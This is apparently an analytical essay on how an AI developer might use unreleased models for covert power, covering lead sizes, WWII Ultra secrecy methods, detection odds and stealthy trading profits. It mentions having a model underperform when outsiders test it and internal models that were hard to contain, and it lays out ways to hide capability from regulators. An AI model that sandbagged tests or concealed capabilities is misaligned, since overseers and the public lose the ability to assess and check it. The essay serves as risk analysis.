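# How an AI developer could turn unreleased models into economic, political or military power

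## What is an unreleased AI lead, and how large is it now?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Two of the most prominent, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), also have models that no customer can use, some of them stronger than anything either company sells. A developer's unreleased lead is the gap between what its best internal model can do and what outsiders can do with the models available to them.

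Such a lead could give power to the company or to the few people who run it. Economic power here means money and control over things that others need. Political power means influence over who governs and which laws pass. Military power means the ability to use or threaten force, including cyberattacks, or to make an armed force depend on what the developer supplies. Whether a developer could gain any of these without revealing the model depends first on how big the lead is and how long it lasts.

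### From training to public release

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict very large quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as honest and harmless assistants.

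A developer's staff usually start using a model well before outsiders can. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model for real work, whether or not outsiders ever get access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff widely used Claude Mythos Preview while it was still in development. After internal deployment, a developer may release a model to chosen partners or governments and then to the public, though some models never reach public release.

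The model a company uses internally can also differ from the one it sells. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request and keep for their own research. Internal models may also have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs. A developer can therefore keep some of its lead after a public release, because customers get the same underlying model with more refusals and fewer permissions.

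A developer's best model is available internally first because, after training it, the developer does safety training, tests the model and builds misuse filters before selling it. Staff can use the model throughout this period. By the time customers get it, work on the successor has normally begun.

### How large the lead is

The most direct measure of an unreleased lead is the number of months between internal use and release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled holding back the first Claude for roughly six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) gives two later cases. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and had still not released it the following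 April.

The current figure looks similar. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published charts of Anthropic's progress since 2023. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The oldest had therefore been unreleased for about four months, though a research model that nobody means to sell can stay unreleased indefinitely. OpenAI's equivalent chart, from November, includes one unreleased model.

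Months are an imperfect measure of a lead because the same number of months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Measuring a lead in months also depends on dates that only the company knows. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems have no release schedule and can change continuously, so there may be no clear day on which a new model arrived.

The research group Epoch AI combines many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on that scale, or four months. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On Anthropic's own capability chart, the November internal model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale.

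METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. If time horizons doubled every four months, a developer's unreleased model that was six months ahead of the one its customers use would have a time horizon nearly three times as long.

Both measures rely largely on tasks with checkable answers, so a model could be much better at judging a negotiation or a market and score only slightly higher on either. Pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that Kaplan and OpenAI published, leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. All of these comparisons also depend on computing power, because a model can do far more when it is given more of it while running. For that reason, Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose how much of their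 computing power goes to internal models.

Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities and four months behind overall.

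Epoch's gaps are between released models, so they understate how far outsiders may be from the best model that exists. Suppose the best closed model on sale is four months ahead of the best open one, and its developer has an internal model three months ahead of the one on sale. A paying customer is then three months behind the developer, and someone who relies on open models is seven months behind. A rival developer with its own unreleased model may not be behind at all, so a developer can have a large lead over the public and almost none over its nearest competitor. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case.

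### What has come to light

The clearest evidence of what unreleased models can do comes from mathematics. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. The hypothesis predicts where the zeros of a certain function lie, and mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them lie there. An unreleased research version of Claude raised that bound to 67.2%. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

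In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, again using an unreleased research version. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published it as code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The public had known since August that Anthropic had a strong mathematical model, but didn't learn how strong it was until Alpöge decided to speak. In a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that waiting any longer would have been unbearable.

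This is strong evidence of hidden capability, but skill at proofs is unusually easy to demonstrate because anyone can run the Lean check. No similar check exists for skill at lobbying or picking shares, and a model that excels at proofs may not excel at either.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be released safely. They said the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also told Mills they feared that executives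 would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither company disputed that the stronger models exist.

The sources are anonymous and gave no test scores. Worried staff have reason to stress the danger, and a company that had gone public days earlier had little reason to play down its models. Still, Kaplan's charts, which appeared ten days later, fit the account, at least for Anthropic. The policy under debate matters most for the question of power, because if developers stop releasing their best models, product launches will no longer bring the unreleased lead to an end.

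### Why the gap could widen

AI that speeds up AI research could cause an unreleased lead, because a developer can use its best model to help build the next one before anyone else has access to it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, said the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer.

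The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved estimated a speed-up of about two times on well-specified tasks. Readers cannot evaluate that estimate themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

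Safety delays are the other cause. Delaying a release prolongs the lead because the public has to wait for a model the developer already has, but pausing training tends to shrink the lead because it holds back the internal frontier. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026, and that Anthropic halted training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July. In November, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused model launches, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

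Forecasters expect the last two steps to have modest effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, perhaps slightly more, and that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days, but they use a model from Lifland's organisation, so the results are not independent. They explain that the delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

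*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the 14-day promise as covering "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The promise doesn't stop staff from using the new model on its first day to design products or study a market.

### Exclusive access, and how much a few months could hold

Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to fall because training costs are rising, the first developer to automate its research could pull away from the rest, and governments may merge projects. They think the remaining developers would keep their most dangerous capabilities to themselves and delay sharing the others.

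Access could also narrow inside each company. Security rules would shut out ordinary staff, while a chief executive might demand an exemption. Automated researchers would replace the people who now need the best models for their work. Eventually, only a handful of people could have access, and they might be able to hide how good the models are, for instance by instructing a model to underperform when outsiders test it.

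The argument depends heavily on how much AI progress can happen in a few months. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Davidson later kept that estimate and added a chance of about 60% for three years of progress within one year, and about 10% for ten years of progress within four months. At three years of progress in four months, nine times the normal pace, a three-month lead would amount to more than two years of ordinary progress.

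These figures come from a simple model whose main inputs are matters of judgement, and they apply only after full automation. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its successor without human intervention but might be able to soon. At METR's factor of two, a four-month lead is equivalent to about eight months of progress at the slower rate, which is a useful advantage but much smaller than the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

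### Why leads shrink

Davidson and colleagues also list reasons to doubt their own view, though they think these reasons are weaker overall. More than twenty groups have trained near-frontier models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year, so less wealthy groups can often match a frontier model a year or two later. Higher profits attract new entrants. Epoch measured a lag of only four months in 2026, which suggests that followers have caught up faster than the study estimated.

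Limited computing power may also hold rivals back less than it seems. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A rival that learned the methods might not need a larger data centre.

Theft could end a lead very quickly, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) has the model. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as a main reason for the six-week delay. Leaks of information do less damage to a lead. Mills's sources revealed that stronger models exist. From this, rivals can learn what is possible but not how to do it.

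Keeping a model unreleased slows competitors by preventing them from training their own models on its outputs, as they can when a model is on sale. This practice is called distillation.

How these forces balance depends on the pace of progress. If progress accelerated, followers could stay four months behind for years while the gap in capability grew, because each month would bring more progress than the last.

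### Holding a lead and using it

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful model creates risks as soon as it exists, because someone may steal it or an employee may misuse it. It also argues that the public would not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such a model.

A developer needs a channel, meaning a route for turning its lead into money, influence or force, and most channels depend on people and things it does not control. A forecast of share prices earns nothing without capital and someone to trade with, and a weapon design needs a factory. How long the lead lasts matters as much. Four months is ample for a trade that takes an afternoon but short for a new product. A lead of that length will probably close before any work that needs a factory is done, unless the developer can keep renewing it.

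## How can a secret advantage be used without giving it away?

A developer has to use an unreleased model to gain anything from it, but outsiders may infer from the results that the model exists. Britain faced the same problem in the Second World War. Its codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of the enemy's most important messages, including German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Britain had to act on Ultra to benefit from it, but Germany would have changed its ciphers if it had realised why British operations kept succeeding.

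### How the Allies used Ultra

*The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1993) describes how Britain used decrypted messages to attack supply ships in the Mediterranean without revealing that it could read them. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. At two or three stages of the war, British forces sank 40 to 60% of the ships crossing to north Africa. Before each attack, commanders placed an aircraft or submarine where it would sight the ship and send a signal that the enemy would intercept. The crew didn't know they had been sent there on purpose. Germany and Italy concluded that Britain had 400 submarines and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had 25 submarines and three aircraft.

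The sighting was a cover explanation, which is an ordinary account of a success, true or false, that leaves out the hidden capability. This one was partly true because the aircraft had seen the ship.

Ultra was harder to conceal in the Atlantic. Britain used it there mainly to steer convoys away from German submarines (U-boats), so there was no encounter that a staged sighting could explain. More U-boats were at sea each month, yet they were finding fewer convoys. Britain therefore spread a story that its radar could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away, partly by telling its pilots to repeat it if they were captured and interrogated. When Germany investigated whether Enigma was still safe, its cipher experts insisted that it was, and the investigators blamed radar.

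By 1944 the Allies had written rules for using Ultra intelligence without exposing its source. A declassified report on the website of the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, reproduces the rules that the War Department issued that March. Commanders could not attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed unless they also sent reconnaissance. They could tell pilots only what reconnaissance might have shown, and had to omit exact times, places and ship names from orders to units that did not know about Ultra. They could not put the source at any risk for a "momentary tactical advantage".

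Sometimes ordinary activity provided enough cover. The same report describes a period when Allied aircraft were attacking villages behind the German front every day. If Ultra showed a German division assembling in one village, commanders could add that village to the next list of targets.

### What the secrecy cost

Under the reconnaissance rule, a convoy could not be attacked if no aircraft could reach it in time. Secrecy also kept intelligence from people who could have used it. A congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor found that US officials had valued the secret that they had broken Japanese codes more than the information in the messages, and had left many policymakers uninformed.

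Disguised intelligence was also easy to dismiss. Early in the war, Britain passed on its best decrypts as reports from secret agents, and some officials who received them threw them away as worthless. In 1944 and 1945, American staff gave a French army accurate estimates of the German forces facing it but couldn't reveal their source. The French protested for about six months before they began to trust the estimates. A developer's partner could likewise disbelieve advice that the developer doesn't explain.

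The NSA report nonetheless concludes that the rules allowed the fullest possible use of the intelligence. The committee that reached this verdict was responsible for protecting codebreaking and so had reason to approve of the rules, but the gains were certainly large. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), an earlier lecture with the same title, credits rerouting convoys with saving about 350 ships in the second half of 1941.

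The earlier lecture also describes a setback that no cover explanation could have prevented. Germany responded to its shipping losses by sending more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean, and by the end of 1941 these had cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts. Germany didn't know about Ultra, but the losses alone were reason enough to respond. A company losing customers to an AI developer would also have reason to respond, even if it didn't know about the developer's unreleased model.

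The most famous story of a sacrifice made to protect a secret advantage is false. According to the story, Winston Churchill knew that German bombers would attack Coventry on 14 November 1940 and left the city undefended to protect Ultra. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces it to three books, beginning with F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*. Gilbert (2008) shows from the archives that the decrypts revealed a large raid but not its target. Air intelligence expected an attack on London or the south-east, and Churchill turned back from a weekend in the country to wait for it on the Air Ministry roof. When German radio beams pointed to Coventry, the Air Ministry sent fighters to patrol over the city, bombers to attack the German airfields, and fire engines from the surrounding area. Keith Batey, a Bletchley codebreaker quoted in The Week's *History detective*, wrote that he and his colleagues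 had not broken any keys for several days before the raid.

### What an observer can infer

Whether outsiders discover a hidden capability depends on how they weigh the evidence. Suppose an observer wonders whether a successful investment fund is secretly using a model far better than any on sale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

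The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the fund has the model, divided by the probability of seeing it if the fund doesn't. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the probability that the fund has the model.

Suppose that ordinary good funds make money in 55% of months and a fund with the hidden model does so in 70%. Each winning month then multiplies an observer's odds that the fund has the model by 0.70/0.55, or about 1.27, and each losing month multiplies them by 0.30/0.45, or about 0.67. An observer who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 would need to see 29 wins in a row to reach even odds.

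Even the fund with the model loses three months in ten, so the real wait is much longer. Because the ratios multiply, the average has to use logarithms. Each month adds an average of 0.7 × ln(1.27) + 0.3 × ln(0.67), or about 0.0472, to the logarithm of the odds. The observer needs a total of ln(1,000), or about 6.91, which takes about 146 months, just over twelve years. Because of luck, a wait of six or eighteen years would not be surprising.

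The calculation assumes that months are independent and that the observer looks only at whether the fund made money. A single month of enormous profit could be as much evidence of an advantage as years of ordinary wins. The observer would also need less time if results came more often. If the same percentages applied to days, 146 trading days would take about seven months.

The observer's starting odds also matter. Hinsley explains German confidence in Enigma partly by a failure to imagine the methods and machines that Britain had built. The cipher experts thought it almost impossible that anyone was reading Enigma regularly, so they looked for other explanations even when the evidence was strong. A developer cannot count on the same disbelief. Anthropic has published charts that include its unreleased models, and anyone who learned that a remarkable fund belonged to an AI company would suspect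 a hidden model early. If the observer starts at odds of 1 to 10, the average wait falls from 146 months to 49.

### The trade-off between scale and secrecy

A fund that wins more often makes more money, but it also attracts suspicion sooner. In the table, only the win rate of the fund with the model varies. The starting odds stay at 1 to 1,000, and an ordinary good fund's win rate stays at 55%. "Extra wins" are wins beyond the number expected from the ordinary fund over the same period.

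| Months won | Average wait for even odds | Extra wins by then |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,356 months | 68 |
| 70% | 146 months | 22 |
| 80% | 50 months | 13 |
| 90% | 24 months | 8 |

If the fund doubles its advantage over an ordinary one, the wait until it has an even chance of being detected falls to roughly a quarter, so it collects roughly half as many extra wins in that time. A fund that holds back can take more in total if it has the time, but at 60% the wait is 113 years.

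If an AI developer's lead lasts four months, none of the funds in the table would reach even odds of detection before the lead ran out, so the developer would have little reason to limit its use of the advantage. Britain expected to need Ultra for the rest of the war, so it made sense to let one convoy go in order to sink many later. A developer is in a similar position only if it can keep renewing its lead, or if exposure would bring a lasting penalty, such as new regulation or a government takeover. Acting quickly protects the developer less where results come quickly, since an observer who could judge the 90% fund by its daily results would need only about 24 trading days.

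### What makes a channel revealing

Whether a channel gives the capability away depends largely on four properties. One is the size of its footprint, the evidence it leaves for outsiders, such as trades, filings, patents, intrusions or unusual success. A larger footprint gives observers more to compare with what an ordinary company would produce, and it often attracts more observers. Small gains can go unnoticed among ordinary ones, as the extra village did among the daily air attacks.

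The quality of the cover explanation matters because observers compare the success with what that explanation would produce. In the example of the fund that wins 70% of months, observers might believe that a few brilliant managers honestly win 65%. If they initially think a brilliant manager is 1,000 times as likely as a hidden model, the average wait before they consider the two equally likely rises from 146 months to 1,227, or about a century. A good cover explanation also has to survive checking. The Germans could intercept the sighting signal themselves, but a journalist looking into an invented star trader would find no earlier career.

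A cover story can't mislead people who know the secret directly, so it helps less as more people and counterparties have to know. Bletchley had about 7,000 staff by early 1944, and Germany never learned the secret. But the Soviet Union did. Britain sent it summaries of Ultra, attributed to senior German officers leaking through Switzerland, while a Soviet agent at Bletchley was handing over the decrypts themselves. In the field, the Allies tried to limit who knew. According to a US Army study in the NSA records, only about 28 officers served as Ultra representatives with American commands in Europe. They worked from private offices, often a guarded tent or trailer, that only people cleared for Ultra could enter. An AI company may need investors, suppliers or brokers to cooperate, and it has no wartime secrecy law to keep its staff quiet.

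Finally, some successes are enough to reveal a secret ability. Sinking a ship did not prove that a navy was reading the enemy's messages, because navies also found and sank ships without doing so. A long, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be nearly conclusive evidence of a powerful model, because hardly anyone would believe that a mathematician had written it unaided. A developer could use such a model in secret only by keeping results like that to itself, or by applying the same skill to work where people already expect occasional brilliance.

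### Hiding the action, the actor or the capability

Outsiders may fail to notice that anything happened, fail to learn who did it, or fail to learn how. In the Mediterranean, the Germans knew that Britain was sinking their ships, so Ultra's secrecy depended entirely on hiding how Britain found them. Rerouting convoys came closer to hiding the action itself. A U-boat captain who saw an empty sea could not tell that a convoy had avoided him, although the pattern across many patrols was suspicious.

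Hiding the action is the safest of these options as long as it stays hidden, but it suits some aims better than others. For example, a company might read a rival's plans without the rival noticing, yet any profits it made from them would still appear in its own accounts.

A developer can hide its role, for instance behind a shell company or an anonymous account, but this works well only when many others could have done the same thing. If investigators concluded that an attack required a model more capable than any on sale, they would have few suspects, because few developers could have built one.

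A developer that hides only the capability can act in its own name. It can sign contracts, own the profits and take credit for its success, as long as people attribute that success to talented staff or good luck. Anthropic or OpenAI could still hide how good its unreleased models are at a particular task, and whether a particular success came from one of them.

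## Could a developer make a fortune in financial markets unnoticed?

Trading depends less on other people than most ways of turning a model into power. A developer with capital and a broker could start trading with an unreleased model the day it finishes training, and the people on the other side of its trades wouldn't need to know who was buying. The developer could profit by making better forecasts from public data, by knowing in advance how its own announcements will move other companies' shares, or by finding a flaw in a company or currency that investors haven't noticed.

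Forecasting is the easiest of these to hide, but would probably earn little compared with what developers already make by selling AI. The other two could earn much more per trade, but both usually pay only after an announcement, so investigators know when to look for suspicious trades.

### Can AI models forecast prices?

The models on sale show little sign of being able to beat the market. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models manage simulated portfolios of large US companies' shares through the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The models received prices, indicators and headlines, and could trade once a week. Wang then measured each portfolio's alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what anyone could have earned from the same exposure to the market and to common investment styles, such as buying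 growth stocks.

In 91 runs, no alpha was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Random shares from the same industries would have done about as well as those the models picked. In the 2020 crash, the models cut their shareholdings from 69% of the portfolio at the market's peak to 14% at the bottom, and then missed much of the recovery.

A year of returns is too noisy to reveal a small edge. In a typical run, alpha would have had to be roughly 14% a year to be statistically significant. Individual trades are more informative. Across 9,101 purchases and sales, the average gain relative to the market over the next five days was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. This is good evidence that these models had no large edge, but they were small to mid-size, and none was the strongest on sale. An unreleased model could be considerably better.

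Old prices are a poor test of a better model because the model may have memorised them. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which could have been chance. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a smaller test on five technology stocks, likewise found that standard models lost much of their apparent advantage on periods they had not memorised. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes attempts to prevent this by hiding company names and dates from the model.

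The timing of news can also make a worthless strategy look good. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but many of those headlines had come out after the market closed. When the rule could act only on news that was already public, it lost 0.07% per trade.

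A developer would face the same difficulty with its own unreleased model. The only clean test uses market data from after the model's training data ended, which may cover just a few months. If the model made hundreds of varied trades, a large edge would show up within weeks, but a small one might take longer to confirm than the developer's lead lasts.

In public, hedge funds mostly describe using AI to save time. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) covers a conference in New York in October 2026. Bridgewater described a system that draws on more than 100 million documents to suggest research questions to its investors. A business owned by Apollo said it could prepare a proposed portfolio of loans in minutes instead of two or three days. Citadel Securities tested whether AI could spot internal projects that were heading for trouble. Among projects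 officially on track, 18% of those the system flagged slipped within three months, compared with 10% of those it didn't flag.

These examples describe how AI is used but don't include returns, although an earlier headline in Robinson's newsletter credits an AI system at the hedge fund Balyasny with beating market odds on mergers. A fund with a very profitable method would have good reason not to describe it at a conference, so the lack of impressive reported returns is only weak evidence that none exist. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, 2026) reports that better mathematical ability means models can plausibly help with the research behind trading strategies. Unreleased models have been most impressive in mathematics, so a developer might gain more by having its model invent strategies than by asking it which shares to buy.

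A developer profits only from the skill that its model has and its rivals lack. Hedge funds can buy the best released models, and their trading will push prices towards whatever those models can work out from public data. The funds also have advantages of their own, such as Coatue's decades of notes on its investment decisions and how they turned out. Some developers may be better placed than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an affiliate of a hedge fund.

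### How much a good forecast could earn

Even a perfect forecaster can't buy unlimited amounts at today's price. Market impact is the movement of a price against a trader caused by the trader's own orders. Researchers have found that it grows roughly with the square root of the order's size:

price movement = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Volatility is the typical size of a day's price change, and researchers estimate the coefficient c from trading records. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), which uses Tokyo Stock Exchange data, ranks the law among the most robust regularities found in 30 years. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested it on Apple's shares and estimated c at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias.

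Suppose a model correctly predicts that a share will rise by 1%. The share has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $1 billion, and c is 1. The developer should keep buying until its own orders have pushed the price up by the full 1%, because any further shares would cost as much as they will soon be worth. Setting the price movement to 1% gives:

1% = 1 × 2% × √(order size ÷ $1 billion)

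The square root must be one half, so the best order is a quarter of the day's volume, or $250 million. The extra cost rises along a square-root curve from almost nothing on the first shares to 1% on the last, so it averages two thirds of 1%, or 0.67%. The developer keeps the remaining 0.33% of $250 million, about $0.83 million.

This calculation is probably too generous. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the law holds for orders that make up a small share of volume and are neither very fast nor very slow. *Co-impact* (2018) found that it worked fairly well for orders of about 0.1% to 10% of volume, and an order of 25% is well outside that range. The calculation also assumes that the developer can then sell without moving the price. The next table shows the results under other assumptions for a developer that makes ten such trades on each of 252 trading days.

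| Assumption | Best order | Profit per trade | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $250 million | $0.83 million | $2.1 billion |
| Order capped at 10% of volume | $100 million | $0.58 million | $1.5 billion |
| Selling costs as much as buying | $62.5 million | $0.21 million | $0.5 billion |
| Edge of 0.5%, free selling | $62.5 million | $0.10 million | $0.3 billion |

Profit depends on the cube of the edge, so halving the edge cuts the profit to an eighth. A coefficient below 1, as in the Apple study, would raise all of these figures. But finding ten large companies every day whose shares are each mispriced by 1% would be extraordinarily hard. In Wang's test, even the top of the interval for the average trade was under 0.1%.

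Developers bring in far more from their ordinary business than they would from trading. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports revenue of about $2 billion a month at OpenAI in March 2026, and an annual rate of more than $47 billion at Anthropic in May. The most generous estimate of trading profits, $2.1 billion a year, is about one month of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, a developer would make about $700 million over a four-month lead. This compares trading profit with revenue, though, and trading needs few staff. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, so an extra $2.1 billion would have covered about a quarter of it.

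The Medallion fund, the most successful known trading operation, has also run into limits on its size. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, runs the fund using statistical models. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return from 1988 to 2018 at 66% a year before fees and 39% after them. Renaissance nonetheless kept the fund to around $10 billion, paid out profits instead of reinvesting them all, and removed outside investors, because larger trades would have moved prices too much. A developer that earned 66% on $10 billion would make $6.6 billion a year, roughly 14% of Anthropic's revenue as of May 2026.

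Medallion is more encouraging for a developer that cares mainly about secrecy. Investors have known about its returns for decades without learning how it makes them. People already accept that a few mathematicians can beat the market, so a trading firm has a cover story that few other businesses have.

The cover would be weaker if somebody could watch the results closely. In the most generous case in the table, if each trade lasts a day and the ten trades are independent, the developer would make money on about 70% of days. A sceptical observer of the daily results would reach even odds after about seven months, as for the imaginary fund with the same win rate. Capping orders at 10% of volume makes each one harder to notice but also makes the profits steadier. The developer would then make money on about 82% of days, and the same observer would need only about two months.

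Few people could watch the trading that closely. Other traders see only anonymous orders, but a broker sees the whole account, and large traders and shareholders must file reports. Splitting the trades among several brokers would hide the pattern from each of them, though not necessarily from regulators. Four months of unnoticed trading on an edge of this kind seems quite achievable, but it would earn the developer a useful sum of money without giving it much power.

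### Trading ahead of one's own announcements

A developer knows when it will release a model and roughly what the model can do. Since 2025, other companies' share prices have moved sharply after several AI announcements.

| Announcement | Share price changes |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Nvidia −17.0%, Alibaba +2.9% |
| Anthropic's Claude Cowork plug-ins, early 2026 | Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each down more than 15% |
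| Anthropic's blog post on COBOL, February 2026 | IBM down more than 13% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, July 2026 | Zhipu AI −35.1%, MiniMax −17.1%, Nvidia −4.6% |

Taboga attributes the first fall to DeepSeek's reported training costs, which were so low that investors expected developers to need fewer chips. Kimi K3 sold at prices closer to those of its leading competitors, and the biggest losses were at rival Chinese developers. Taboga warns that neither set of changes measures the effect of the release alone, because companies were reporting earnings in both periods and, in July, investors were also reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

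The Cowork plug-ins adapted Anthropic's workplace assistant to fields such as law and finance. *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026) reports that some investors saw the tool as a replacement for products businesses already paid for. *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) describes a broad fall in software shares. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that its coding tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, a 1959 language still used on some mainframe computers. IBM's shares had their steepest daily fall since 2000, according to *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (Thomas, 2026).

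Advance knowledge of a fall like IBM's would be worth much more than a 1% forecast. A trader can profit from a fall by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price. Suppose the developer sells short $1 billion of the same imaginary share over ten days, keeping to 10% of volume. By the square-root law, its sales would push the price down by about 2%, and it would sell at an average of 1.3% below the starting price. If the price then ended 13% below where it started, the developer would make about $117 million, before the cost of pushing the price up as it bought the shares back, which is as much as 140 of the forecasting trades would make.

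The difficulty is knowing which shares will move. The cases in the table are the ones that made the news, and most releases move prices much less. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined 29 releases by five leading developers and found that, in the three days around a release, the shares most exposed to AI beat the least exposed by about 1.1% on average. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that trading in one group of vulnerable companies roughly doubled around an event in February 2026, but that only part of this attention led to large price falls.

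IBM's fall would have been particularly hard to predict. It followed a blog post about a tool that Anthropic already sold and that anyone could already have tested on COBOL. A developer's advantage in such a case is knowing what it is about to publish, which doesn't require a lead in unreleased models. A large lead would help mainly by making the eventual release more surprising.

Unlike a forecaster, a developer that trades on its own release also has to make something public before the price will move, and it can't repeat the trade until it has another surprise to announce. Regulators routinely look at who traded just before a sharp fall, so a developer that shorted IBM days before its own post would be an obvious suspect, though that matters less if the trade was legal.

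### What US law allows

In the United States, it would often be legal for a developer to trade on knowledge that others lack. Insider-trading law concerns material non-public information, meaning undisclosed facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. The main rules come from Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which targets deception. A trader who knows more than the person on the other side of a trade breaks these rules only by also deceiving someone, usually by breaching a duty to shareholders or to whoever supplied the information.

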